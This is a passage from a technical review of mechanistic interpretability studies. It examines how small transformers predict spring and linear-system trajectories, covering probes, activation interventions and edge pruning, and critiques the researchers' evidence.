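The matrix exponential does best on every test. The figures in the first and last rows are each the highest among the 25 models, so figures for different methods may come from different models. In the last row, the best model for the multistep and Taylor intermediates had four layers and a width of four. The best model for the matrix exponential had four layers and a width of eight, and its mean squared error was about ten times lower, at 0.00035 against 0.0037.

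The middle row is the easiest to explain in another way, because model size alone could make accuracy and encoding rise together. The 25 models differ in size, larger models tend to be more accurate, and a wider activation vector gives a linear probe more numbers to work with. Size would not explain why the correlation is strongest for the matrix exponential, but the differences between the methods rest on only 25 models.

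The last row falls somewhat short of Kantamneni and colleagues' third criterion, which requires the intermediate to explain almost all the variance of some set of activations. Even in the best model, the matrix exponential leaves 22% unexplained. It also has a small built-in advantage over the other matrices, because three of its distinct entries vary between springs, compared with two for each of the others, and a regression with more varying inputs can explain more variance.

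Accuracy gives a separate reason to doubt the other two methods. If a model knew A and Δt exactly and took one third-order Taylor step for a spring released from position 1, its mean squared error in position would be about 68 over the training range of time steps. A model with an error of 0.00035 cannot be predicting this way. But this argument concerns the final prediction and does not explain why probes can read AΔt and its cube from the same networks.

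### By-products of the matrix exponential

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the multistep and Taylor scores were by-products of activations containing exp(AΔt), which would also let a probe estimate the other two matrices.

For springs with a single frequency, the nonzero entries of AΔt are proportional to θ, and the entries of exp(AΔt) are multiples of sin θ and cos θ. When θ is uniform over a full cycle, the best linear fit on sin θ and cos θ explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in θ. A probe would therefore recover much of AΔt from activations that encoded only the matrix exponential. If the frequency also varies over the training range, the explained variance falls to 39% and 44% for the two nonzero entries.

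Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by running their probes on synthetic activations generated from exp(AΔt) alone. The multistep and Taylor intermediates scored close to their values in the trained models, both for encoding and for explained variance, so a model could get those scores without using either method. The agreement is somewhat better than the calculation above suggests, which may be due to how they built the synthetic activations or averaged the scores over matrix entries.

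The matrix exponential's own scores could also be by-products of something else. Kantamneni and colleagues report no test of this, but two alternatives can be ruled out fairly well by calculation. If the activations held ω and Δt as separate numbers, as the textbook solution would require, a linear probe could not recover cos θ at all, because over a full cycle cos θ is uncorrelated with both. If a model used the two-term rule and stored only cos θ, a probe could read the two diagonal entries of exp(AΔt) perfectly and the other two not at all, giving an average score of 0.5, well below 0.84.

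These tests cannot rule out least squares, because a model that fits the one-step map by regression would arrive at the same matrix on noise-free data and pass all of them. The probes are evidence that the best models represent the one-step map, but they don't show how the models obtain it.

Short contexts could help, because the springs have a property that general least squares cannot exploit. Without friction the energy is constant, so two consecutive states determine the frequency:

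ω² = (v₁² − v₀²)/(x₀² − x₁²).

For the example spring, the states (1, 0) and (0.878, −0.479) give ω = 1. They also determine cos θ and sin θ, and therefore the whole map. Unregularised least squares needs a third state, so an accurate prediction after only two would show that a model had learned something specific to springs. Kantamneni and colleagues report how accuracy changes with context length but do not use these results to distinguish a spring-specific method from least squares.

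### Adding friction

If the damping coefficient γ is smaller than ω, the spring is underdamped and swings back and forth with shrinking amplitude. If γ is larger than ω, it is overdamped and returns to rest without swinging.

Kantamneni and colleagues generated 5,000 series of 32 states for each case, drawing γ between 0 and ω for underdamped springs and between ω and 1.5π for overdamped ones. To stop the motion from dying out too soon, they limited the time step to a thirteenth of the spring's frictionless period, which keeps θ below 2π/13, or about 0.48. Probe scores for models trained on underdamped springs were much lower than before.

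| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The matrix exponential no longer stands out from the multistep method, and a regression on all three intermediates explains less than a quarter of the variance in the activations.

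The scores are nearly tied because the time step is capped, and when steps are short the two intermediates differ by little more than a constant matrix. For a frictionless spring, sin θ and θ differ by at most 0.019 over the permitted range, so these probes could not have distinguished the two methods even if the scores had been high.

The cap also makes approximate methods much more viable for a model. For a frictionless spring released from rest, one Euler step misplaces the weight by at most 11% of the amplitude, and by 3% at the average time step. A third-order Taylor step is off by at most 0.2%. Accuracy is therefore only weak evidence against these methods here, unlike in the frictionless case.

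The underdamped experiment differs from the frictionless one in having friction, shorter time steps and shorter sequences. Kantamneni and colleagues do not report probing frictionless models trained on short steps, which would have shown whether friction caused the change.

### From underdamped to overdamped motion

Kantamneni and colleagues trained some models only on underdamped springs and, for comparison, others on equal parts underdamped and overdamped springs. The models trained only on underdamped springs also predicted overdamped motion. The researchers found this surprising because the textbook solutions have different forms. An underdamped spring follows a decaying exponential multiplied by sines and cosines, and an overdamped one follows exponentials alone. Kantamneni and colleagues infer that the models use a numerical method that suits both.

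The one-step map shows why such generalisation is possible. It changes smoothly as γ passes ω, even though the usual formula for it switches from trigonometric to exponential functions. With ω = 1 and Δt = 0.4, an underdamped spring with γ = 0.9 has the map with rows

(0.937, 0.278) and (−0.278, 0.437).

An overdamped spring with γ = 1.1 has the map with rows

(0.940, 0.259) and (−0.259, 0.370).

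A model that estimates this map from the context and multiplies the current state by it should treat the two springs the same way. However, the overdamped data also include springs much further from the boundary, with γ up to six times ω.

This result is good evidence against a model that has memorised the form of underdamped curves. It does not favour the matrix exponential over the other candidates, because least squares, multistep methods and Taylor expansions all work for both kinds of spring. So does the version of the two-term rule that allows for friction,

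sₜ₊₁ = p sₜ − q sₜ₋₁,

where p is the sum of the diagonal entries of the one-step map and q = e^(−2γΔt) is its determinant. For the overdamped spring above, p is 1.310 and q is 0.415.

Transformers trained on differential equations do not typically generalise this way. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with nine million parameters to solve differential equations in context, a task that reduces to least squares. Its mean squared error was about 0.0001 on familiar data, but rose to near 1 when the equation's parameters, the smoothness of the driving force or the range of starting conditions changed. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks differ and the changes may have been larger here. But the second result shows that a transformer can be accurate on its training distribution without having learned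 a more general procedure.

### Why the scores fell

Kantamneni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the low scores on underdamped springs, and their own measurements bear on each.

They suggest that the models may use a method not on their list. The small share of explained variance fits this, since a model that relied on any of the three matrices would probably devote more of its activations to it. The method might change when friction is added because the short time steps make cruder methods accurate enough. If the method is a Taylor expansion, it is probably of third order or lower, since probing showed that these models encode higher powers of AΔt only poorly.

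The models may use the two-term rule with p and q, which is exact for every damped spring, requires two numbers from the context instead of the matrix's four, and would explain the generalisation to overdamped motion. Nobody has probed these models for p and q. An even simpler possibility is 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁, which continues the latest change and requires no knowledge of the spring. For a frictionless spring at the average time step, its error is only about 6% of the present state. A model could start from such a fixed rule and use the context only for a small correction. The spring's one-step map would then explain little of the variation in the model's activations.

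They next suggest that friction makes precise prediction unnecessary, because every trajectory decays towards zero. The sampling ranges support this, since with average damping and an average time step, the oscillation has shrunk to about 2% of its starting size by the last state. The training loss is a squared error, so mistakes at that point add almost nothing to it. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the encoding of all three intermediates weakened with context length in underdamped models but not in frictionless ones.

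The decay in the encodings is the strongest evidence for any of the three explanations, but it is incomplete. If decay were the full explanation, probes restricted to the first few steps should score about as well as those on frictionless springs. Kantamneni and colleagues do not report separate scores for early steps. Another test would be to train on trajectories rescaled at each step, so that the next state is as large, and errors in it are penalized as heavily, at the end of a series as at the beginning.

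Finally, they point out that friction gives each matrix more numbers that vary, so a model has more to encode. The count rises from two to three for the multistep intermediate, from two to four for the Taylor intermediate and from three to four for the matrix exponential. The Taylor intermediate gained the most numbers, and its encoding score fell the most, by 0.42. But the other two gained one number each, and the matrix exponential's score fell by 0.30 while the multistep score fell by 0.15.

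This explanation also does little to explain the reverse probe results. Those probes predict the activations from the entries of the matrix, so additional varying entries should help explain the activations. Instead, the share that the matrix exponential explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. A greater number of values might make the matrix harder to read, but it may not be the reason that so much of the activation vector varies with something else.

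All the scores on underdamped springs also come from linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a few models trained on y = wx encoded w quadratically, and they built the Taylor probe to detect such encodings. They did not apply it to damped springs, so a model that stored the right matrix in a nonlinear form would have scored badly.

### Later work on damped springs

Kantamneni and colleagues left the damped case to future work, and later studies have not settled it. The closest is by Duthé and colleagues, who did not probe for the matrix exponential. The limit they found for a single softmax head need not apply to Kantamneni and colleagues' models, because those had residual connections, feed-forward networks and velocities as inputs. Duthé and colleagues also credit the 2024 study with showing that attention acts as an averaging rule with limited frequency response, but that finding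 is their own.

It is well established that transformers can predict damped motion accurately. In *multivariateGPT* (2025), a transformer reconstructed damped oscillator trajectories from their first five points without accumulating error. A version that rounded the measurements into ten bins could not identify the trajectory from those points and instead reproduced a random one from the training data. A plausible damped curve can therefore come from memory as well as from an estimate of the spring. The comparison covered only the trajectories, so it does not show how the successful model worked.

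The closest probing work is on ODEFormer, an 86-million-parameter transformer that reads a trajectory and writes down the differential equation that produced it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations* (Slepukhin, Akinkugbe et al.) probed it on two-dimensional linear systems, a class that includes damped springs. Of the 10,000 systems generated, the paper kept the 2,732 on which ODEFormer did well. The probes recovered the four entries of A more accurately than its eigenvalues, which determine how fast the system decays and oscillates. The paper presents these results as preliminary. Because ODEFormer has to write out the entries of A, finding them in its activations does not show that a model trained only to predict the next state would compute them.

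No one has tested whether the damped models estimate γ and ω themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues initially expected some form of these two numbers to appear in the activations, but every intermediate they tested was a matrix that combines them with the time step. Ahmed and Yang (2026), in *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs*, prove that a transformer can make predictions by first estimating the parameters. Their construction searches coarsely over possible parameter values, refines the best one by gradient descent and feeds the result to a network that approximates the equation's solution. For a damped spring, the intermediates would be γ, ω and the starting state. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and their experiments on trained transformers measure accuracy without examining activations.

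*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 finding by Vafa and colleagues that ordinary transformers can predict orbits accurately without capturing the law behind them. The low scores on underdamped springs could mean that the model likewise predicts the motion without capturing the spring's law, but they could equally mean that it represents the law in a form the linear probes missed.

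## Overwriting activations in oscillator models

To test whether their models use the quantities that the probes found, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the models' activations and checked whether the predictions changed as a given method implies. They used the reverse probe, which takes a value of the intermediate and returns the activations that go with it. They replaced the real activations at one layer with these and let the rest of the network finish the prediction.

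### A trial on y = wx

They first tried this on the 25 models trained on y = wx. They computed the activations for w = 0.5 and inserted them for every series, whatever its true w. Dividing a model's output by the last input x gives the coefficient the model effectively applied. If a series has w = −0.3 and its last input is 0.4, the normal prediction is −0.12. A model that uses the w encoded in the overwritten activations should predict 0.2.

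The intervention worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. The response was nonlinear in two of the partial cases. When a model had encoded w quadratically, the applied coefficients included −0.5 as well as 0.5. Both values have the same square, so these activations determine the coefficient's size but not its sign.

The four successes are strong evidence because the earlier examples in each series still followed the original w, so the coefficient of 0.5 can only have come from the overwritten activations. For these models, the result rules out scaling a known y by a ratio of inputs, a method that never computes w.

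The failures are harder to interpret. Some of these models may not compute w. Others may store it in a form that a regression on w and w² misses, or in several places when the researchers overwrote only one. Overwriting activations can also erase other information the prediction needs, because the new activations vary only with w. For example, if the original activations were the only ones carrying the last input, the prediction would fail even in a model that uses w.

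### Rebuilding the activations for the same spring

For the frictionless springs, Kantamneni and colleagues first ran a test that left the system unchanged. For each of the 25 models and each candidate method, they computed the intermediate from the spring's true frequency and time step, rebuilt the activations from it, and measured how well the model still predicted the motion.

With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models (72%) did better than always predicting the average of the data. With each of the other two methods, only 11 models (44%) did, and the errors were about ten times larger than with the matrix exponential.

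Doing better than guessing is an easy test to pass. Given the ranges from which the springs were drawn, guessing has a mean squared error of about 0.7, while one of the trained models had an error of 0.00035 before any intervention. That model could become a thousand times less accurate and still count as a success, so the tenfold gap between the methods is better evidence than the number of models that passed. Although 18 out of 25 spring models passed and only 4 regression models did, the spring result isn't necessarily clearer, because the regression models had to produce a new answer that contradicted their context, whereas the spring models only had to keep some of their accuracy.

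The other two methods may also have passed because the test only required them to beat guessing. Suppose all springs have ω = 1, the activations hold cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle the spring advances per step, and the remaining layers multiply the present state by the matrix these two numbers form. Activations rebuilt from AΔt can then only be linear functions of θ. Over a full cycle, the best linear fit captures none of the variance of cos θ and 61% of the variance of sin θ, so the squared error is about 70% of the error from guessing. The calculation for (AΔt)³ gives about the same figure. A model that used neither matrix could therefore still beat guessing when its activations were rebuilt from either one.

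For a frictionless spring and a time step shorter than one period (but not exactly half a period), any one of the three matrices determines ω and Δt, and therefore the other two. The test compares how close the activations are to a linear function of each matrix.

### Rebuilding them for a different spring

In the next test, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the system by multiplying the time step by a random factor centred on 1. They recomputed each method's intermediate for the new time step, rebuilt the activations and inserted them into the model. If the model uses the intermediate, it should predict as though the data had been sampled at the new interval.

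The spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5 has the current state (0.540, −0.841). The table shows what a model should predict if it multiplies this state by the matrix in its activations.

| Spring written into the activations | Matrix, first row | Matrix, second row | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1, Δt = 0.5 (unchanged) | (0.878, 0.479) | (−0.479, 0.878) | (0.071, −0.997) |
| ω = 1, Δt = 1 | (0.540, 0.841) | (−0.841, 0.540) | (−0.416, −0.909) |
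| ω = 2, Δt = 0.5 | (0.540, 0.421) | (−1.683, 0.540) | (−0.062, −1.364) |

The researchers show results for two four-layer models, one with the best reverse probes for the matrix exponential and one with the best reverse probes for the two alternative methods. In both models, the matrix exponential gave the most successful intervention across different sizes of change. The researchers found the same pattern when they altered ω, or ω and Δt together.

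This is the strongest evidence in the study, and it also counts against a method not on the researchers' list, the two-term rule sₜ₊₁ = 2cos(θ) sₜ − sₜ₋₁. A model using this rule would take only cos θ from the overwritten activations and still subtract the old previous state. For the change from Δt = 0.5 to Δt = 1, it would predict (−0.294, −0.430), far from the correct (−0.416, −0.909). If the overwriting also erased the previous state, the prediction would be wrong in a different way.

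The study gives no comparable result for models of springs with friction, and its summary table has a cross in place of a ratio for all three methods. The reverse probes explained at most 16% of the variance in those models' activations, so rebuilding the activations from any of the three matrices would have discarded most of what they contained.

### Two routes to the same matrix

The interventions concern what the last part of the network does with exp(AΔt), not how the earlier part obtains it. On noise-free data sampled at even intervals, exp(AΔt) is the one-step map, M, and two successive transitions determine it. Since s₁ = M s₀ and s₂ = M s₁, putting the states side by side as columns gives

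M = [s₁ s₂] [s₀ s₁]⁻¹.

For the spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, the first three states are (1, 0), (0.878, −0.479) and (0.540, −0.841). The matrix to invert has rows (1, 0.878) and (0, −0.479), and its inverse has rows (1, 1.830) and (0, −2.086). Multiplying the matrix with rows (0.878, 0.540) and (−0.479, −0.841) by this inverse gives

M with rows (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878),

which is exp(AΔt). (The arithmetic needs about five decimals. With the rounded states shown here, the upper right entry comes out as 0.482, because the inversion magnifies rounding errors.) The calculation is least squares on past transitions in the smallest case that has a unique answer, so it needs neither the frequency nor the time step.

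A model could also compute M from the oscillator's physics. It would infer ω from the conservation of energy and Δt from the angle between successive states, form the matrix A, and exponentiate AΔt. If it summed the exponential series term by term, a time step near a full period would require terms up to about the 21st power to keep the error below 0.001. A feed-forward network could instead learn the sine and cosine directly.

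Both routes end with the same four numbers, so overwriting those numbers cannot distinguish the routes any better than probing for them can. This argument is based on the definitions and is not a finding of Kantamneni and colleagues.

The same argument applies to the intervention on the time step, even though its name suggests a physical parameter. The researchers change Δt in their own calculation, then insert activations built from the finished matrix exp(AΔt′) into the network. A model that had fitted its matrix by regression would respond in the same way. The plots also label the intervention site as the fourth and last attention layer, by which point most of the model's computation is over.

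"The transformer uses the matrix exponential" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning. The weaker is that the model multiplies the present state by exp(AΔt), which the evidence for frictionless springs supports fairly well. The stronger is that the model also infers γ and ω from past data. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a possible method of this kind in their introduction, in which the transformer infers the two parameters and then runs a numerical simulation, but the interventions don't show that the models infer either one.

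Regression is arguably the simpler explanation of how the spring models arrive at the matrix. In the trial problem, a successful model estimates w from examples of y = wx and applies it to a new x. The spring problem has the same form in two dimensions, with the one-step map in place of w and successive states in place of x and y. Layer-by-layer probes by von Oswald and colleagues also point to regression, though in models that read larger states. Neither the shared form nor the probes are direct evidence about the spring models.

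### "If and only if"

Kantamneni and colleagues say that a model should meet their third and fourth criteria, on explained variance and on interventions, "if and only if" it uses the method. They kept this wording in the journal version.

The equivalence does not hold in general in either direction. A model can use a method even if the intervention fails, for the same reasons that the 16 failures in the regression trial are ambiguous. An intervention can also succeed even if the model uses a different method, if both methods compute the same intermediate. The researchers limit their criteria to methods with a "unique" intermediate, but the one-step map is not unique to exponentiation. A successful intervention shows that the later layers use the intermediate, but identifying the method also requires ruling out every other way of computing that intermediate.

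Their own counts also show that beating guessing is not enough to show that a model uses a method. Of the 25 models, 18 passed the first spring test with the matrix exponential and 11 with the multistep intermediate, so at least four passed with both. If passing showed use, those models would be using two methods at once. Kantamneni and colleagues instead suspect that the other methods' scores are by-products, which is plausible given the calculation above.

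They add that their experiments do not rule out other methods working "in conjunction with the matrix exponential". This caveat is hard to reconcile with the equivalences, but it fits the evidence better. Comparing each overwritten model with the same model before the intervention, rather than with guessing, would show how much another method could be contributing. If the matrix exponential accounted for the whole prediction, rebuilding the activations from it should barely reduce accuracy. A large drop would mean either that something else contributes or that the linear reverse probe reproduces the activations poorly.

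### Experiments that could separate the two routes

One option is to train on uneven time steps and include the time of each observation in the input. Each transition then has its own one-step map, so there is no single one-step matrix to fit. A model that estimates A, or ω, can still combine all the transitions, then apply exp(AΔt) for the next time step. Ahmed and Yang use such data in their proofs, where each token pairs a noisy state with a randomly drawn observation time. In their estimation task, the network returns the starting state and the system's parameters, and in their prediction task, it also receives a query time and returns the state at that time.

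Related work trains networks to separate a system's dynamics from the times at which it is sampled. The model in *Towards Foundation Inference Models that Learn ODEs In-Context* (2025) takes noisy observations made at irregular times and returns the system's vector field, which gives the rate of change at any chosen state. For a spring, the vector field is As, which does not depend on the time step. A later version of the model, in *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026), uses features built from transitions instead of raw trajectories. But these models are trained to output vector fields, so their success would not show that a network trained only to predict the next state also computes them. Similarly, training the spring models on uneven time steps could teach them a method that the original models never learned.

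The original models could also be tested on unevenly sampled data without being given the times. Suppose the spring's first three states come from times 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so that the last is (0.071, −0.997). Fitting one matrix to the two transitions gives rows (0.878, 1.459) and (−0.479, 1.203), and the next prediction is (−1.393, −1.234), with about 3.5 times the spring's true energy. A model that inferred ω from energy conservation would still get ω = 1, because that calculation does not depend on the time between states. It could misjudge the time step, but its predicted state would have the right energy. The prediction's energy could therefore help distinguish regression from inferring ω. The test is imperfect, because a regression learned only from springs might favour maps that conserve energy, and the models might do something else on data unlike their training data.

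Interventions at earlier layers would address the question more directly. If a model infers physical parameters, it should represent ω and Δt (or θ) before exp(AΔt), and changing one of them should make later layers compute a new matrix. In the example, doubling ω and doubling Δt both change θ from 0.5 to 1, but they lead to the two different predictions in the table. If a model responded correctly to each change, it would be hard to explain its behavior as regression. A regression model should instead contain sums over past transitions or a partly finished fit, with no separate representation of the frequency.

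*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) offers a design for overwriting activations. The experimenters trained small transformers on systems such as the logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ(1 − xₜ), with the parameter r as a separate input token. They ran a two-layer model on the same past states with two values of r, copied the attention output at the last position from one run into the other, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that of the first run. Copying in the second layer moved it more than 99.999% of the way, and copying in the first layer about 0.015%. Writing a run's own activations back changed nothing, and a random change of the same size moved the prediction further from the target.

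This design needs no reverse probe, because the replacement activations come from a real run, and its measure is much stricter than doing better than guessing. The layer that carried the parameter differed between training runs, which is a reason to test every layer in every model. However, the network receives r directly, whereas a spring model must infer the frequency and time step from the history. The two runs would therefore need different histories that end in the same state. Copying the whole activation would also not distinguish the two routes, because it would transfer a fitted matrix as readily as a pair of parameters. The experimenters would have to copy only the part of the activation that encodes ω, then check whether the model predicts the motion of a spring with the new frequency and the old time step.

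In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay (2025) found separate directions for diffusion and for the passage of time in the activations of Walrus, a large physics model. Adding the time direction sped simulations up or slowed them down. This suggests that a network can represent the pace of time separately from a physical property, although a change in a one-step map would also explain the change in speed.

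*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) edited the activations of video models, fitted a frequency to the motion predicted after each edit, and scored it on a scale where 0 is the original frequency and 1 is the intended one. This measure would suit the spring models because it shows directly whether an edit changed the frequency. The paper also warns that replacing activations in full does not reveal whether a model has learned a compact physical representation.

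## Pruning a model trained on several interleaved systems

In nearly all the experiments described so far, each sequence came from one system, so a model could use the same procedure at every position. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences that switch between several systems and return to earlier ones. They concluded that their models use one mechanism to predict the first state after a return and another to predict the states that follow.

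### Sequences that return to earlier systems

Each system is linear, noise-free and fully observed, with a state of five numbers and a random orthogonal one-step map. A training sequence has 251 tokens and contains segments from at most 25 systems. One label token opens each segment and a matching one closes it. A system keeps its labels throughout a sequence, but labels are reassigned at random for each sequence, so a model cannot store their meaning in its weights. When a system returns, its trajectory continues from where it stopped.

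A made-up sequence with two-number states shows what the task requires:

- A: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0)
- B: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0)
- A: (0, −1), (1, 0), …

System A turns the state a quarter turn anticlockwise and system B turns it half a turn. When label A appears again, the model has to predict (0, −1). Only the label indicates that A has returned, and it contains no state, so the model has to use it to find A's earlier segment and work out what comes after (−1, 0).

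Predicting (1, 0) is different because the context now includes (0, −1). That state continues A's segment and not B's, so a model can identify which system has returned without using the label. The label would also be enough, as it was one step earlier.

The main model had 12 layers, activations of 128 numbers and 2.42 million weights. Daniels and colleagues also trained models with 3, 6 and 24 layers, which had 212,000 to 10.7 million weights. Each test sequence contained ten states from each of 1 to 19 systems, followed by the opening label of one of those systems and its next ten states. Errors below are median squared errors unless stated otherwise. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

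### Which ability came first

The main model gradually learned to predict the first system in a sequence. After 62.5 million training sequences, its error on the early states was close to that of least squares. Its ability to start afresh on a new system emerged at about 2 million training sequences. Before then, earlier segments interfered with its predictions.

Predictions for the second and later states after a return also improved early. With two systems in the context, the error on the second state was about 0.02 after 20 million sequences. The error on the first state stayed high for much longer, then dropped sharply. The drop began at about 15 million sequences when the context contained one earlier system and at about 25 million when it contained five.

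The two abilities appeared in the same order in the other models. Larger models acquired both sooner, but each ability appeared at a similar overall prediction error on held-out systems across models. The second-state ability began to appear when that error was slightly above 0.1, and the first-state ability when it had fallen to about 0.065.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that the early method removes much of the training pressure to learn a better one. It recognises the system from its states, which works for most tokens, so training strengthens it. Little error then remains at those positions to train the model to use labels. Only predicting the first state after a return to a system requires the label. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

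The two abilities also responded differently to the number of systems in the context. At 62.5 million sequences, the error on the first state stayed near 0.015 regardless of that number, while the errors on later states grew with it. If the model had looked up the system by its label at every position, the errors on later states should not have grown.

### Tests with altered labels and states

Daniels and colleagues changed the test sequences in four ways to find out what the predictions depend on.

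| Change | First state after the final label | Later states |
|---|---|---|
| The label belongs to a different earlier system | Error rises late in training, when it would normally fall | Errors almost unchanged |
| All earlier systems would continue with the same state | Error falls late in training, as usual | With two systems, error on the second state is near 1 instead of 0.01, and later errors are also much higher |
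| The label is new, but an earlier system continues | Error near 1, as for a new system | Accurate until about 30 million sequences, then errors on the second and third states jump |
| The label belongs to an earlier system, but a new system begins | Prediction follows the misleading label | Errors match those after a correct new label |

The first change distinguishes the mechanisms most clearly. If label B introduced the last segment of the made-up sequence, a model that had learned to use labels would predict (−2, 0), which continues B. After seeing (0, −1), it would correctly predict (1, 0).

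The second change removes the information that the later predictions normally use. In the example, B's segment would become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), so both systems continue with (0, −1). Only the label then shows whether (1, 0) or (0, 1) comes next. The trained model could not use the label for this prediction, although by then it was using it to predict the first state.

Daniels and colleagues call the mechanism for later states "Bayesian-style". A Bayesian predictor that ignored the labels would weight each earlier system by how well it explained the latest state, then average the systems' predictions. The researchers add that the model's version is clearly not optimal, because its predictions for the third state after a return were still poor, even though two states are enough to identify the system. Its error on the second state was also too high for a good Bayesian predictor. That error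 was near 1, whereas averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an error of 0.5, and averaging two random orthogonal maps in five dimensions gives about the same.

These failures might occur because the model uses a cruder rule, recognising a returning system by the length of its state alone. Each system starts from its own random state, and orthogonal maps preserve the state's length, so the length could identify the system. Making all the systems continue with the same state also makes these lengths equal, which removes the cue for the whole segment. Daniels and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could do so by giving all the systems starting states of equal length while keeping their next states different.

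The third change shows that labels still have some effect on the later predictions. After about 30 million sequences, a new label made the model treat a familiar system at least partly as a new one. The researchers therefore describe the mechanism as largely independent of the labels.

### Removing connections

These tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs. Daniels and colleagues adapted edge pruning to find out whether the two predictions depend on different parts of the network. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues developed the method for language models in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

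Edge pruning treats the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks. An edge means that one component takes another's output as input. The method freezes the weights and gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1. It trains the masks to preserve performance on one task while penalising the number of edges that remain, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The remaining edges are called a circuit.

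Daniels and colleagues ran the procedure on sequences with five earlier systems, once to preserve the first prediction after a return and once to preserve the second. They rounded the masks, set every removed connection to zero, and then measured mean squared errors.

| Network | Connections | Error on first state | Error on second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
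| Circuit for the first state | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second state | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit keeps less than 1% of the connections. Its error is five times the full model's on its own task and 160 times the full model's on the other task. The two circuits have no connections in common.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random sets of 200 and 40 connections would share about a quarter of one connection on average, so this is informative only if two circuits for the same computation would share many more. They often do. When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a language model for one task from 12 random starting points, pairs of the resulting circuits typically shared 50 to 70% of their combined connections. But in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalized overlap and found two circuits that shared only 4.1%, although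 both performed the same language task perfectly.

The errors on the other task are better evidence of two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but their connections worked across word frequencies, so the team concluded that the underlying computation was the same. They recommend testing each circuit on the other condition before inferring two mechanisms. Daniels and colleagues did this, and each circuit failed on the other task.

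The two tasks could share a stage even if a circuit pruned for one fails on the other. Predicting either state requires an estimate of the returning system's map, so the circuits would be expected to overlap somewhat if the model estimated the map in only one place. But the model may have two copies of that stage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two nodes copy the input and the output is on if either node is on. Either node alone reproduces the output, so a search for the smallest circuit could keep either one. If the transformer has a similar duplicate, the two pruning runs could keep different copies, and the rest of each circuit would still be specific to its task.

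The pruning results are also uncertain because Daniels and colleagues used one arrangement of five systems, did not test the circuits on separate data, and pruned a model from an earlier training run than the one in their other experiments. In their main tests, the returning system is always the first in the sequence. If the pruning data had the same layout, the circuit for the first state could have found the right segment by its position, without using the label.

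### One model, several procedures

Even if the circuits share a stage, the altered labels show that the two predictions depend on different information. When each sequence contains one system, "the model uses least squares" can describe every position after the first few states. Here, that description could be right for the second state after a system returns but incomplete for the first, because at the label the model has no current state to multiply by the fitted map. Averaging the error over a whole segment would hide this difference, since most states in the segment do not require recall.

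Other evidence suggests that transformers can acquire more than one way to learn in context. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied models trained on discrete Markov chains, which jump at random between a fixed set of states. The models implemented four procedures through two kinds of circuit. Daniels and colleagues looked for a similar split in training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They prompted it to translate Spanish sentences into English after two examples with arbitrary labels. Accuracy on the second token of the translation improved gradually, but accuracy on the first jumped at about 50,000 training steps. When they replaced the arbitrary labels with the names of the languages, the gap disappeared. The comparison with dynamical systems is loose, because a language model can often continue an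 English sentence once it has seen the first word.

### The arithmetic inside the circuits

A connection in a pruned circuit shows that one component reads another's output, but not what it computes from that output. The circuit for the second state might fit a map to the matching segment alone, or it might run one regression over the whole context, with more weight on transitions from the matching system. It could solve either problem by gradient descent or by a faster method. All of these algorithms would need components that compare the latest state with earlier ones, and the list of connections would not distinguish them.

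Knowing the whole circuit may not be enough to identify the algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

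The model's second-state predictions are too accurate to come from the similarity lookup described earlier. Among nine earlier states in random directions, the closest match would typically have a cosine of about 0.67 with the present state, and copying its successor would give an error of about 0.66, compared with the model's 0.02. Ordinary least squares over all the transitions would also do badly, because it would fit a single map to different systems. The model therefore probably makes these predictions with a regression that can separate the systems, which is compatible with the token binding and layer-by-layer regression found in models trained on single systems.

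When the model reads the last state of A's earlier segment, it may already compute the state that would come next. It could then predict the first state after A's label by retrieving that result, with no new regression at the label. Alternatively, it could retrieve the old state and A's transitions and do the calculation after the label. Overwriting the activations at the end of the earlier segment with those from another system would not distinguish these possibilities, since both use information from that position. A better test would first probe for the next state there, then change only that prediction and leave the encoded transitions alone.

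Pruning could also put an upper limit on how many steps of an iterative method a circuit could be performing. If each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent, a circuit that passes through three attention layers can perform at most three steps. Daniels and colleagues published a diagram of the circuit for the first state but did not use it to bound the number of steps. Their search also does not require the surviving connections to form a complete path from input to output, so one would first need to check that every kept connection is part of a working path.

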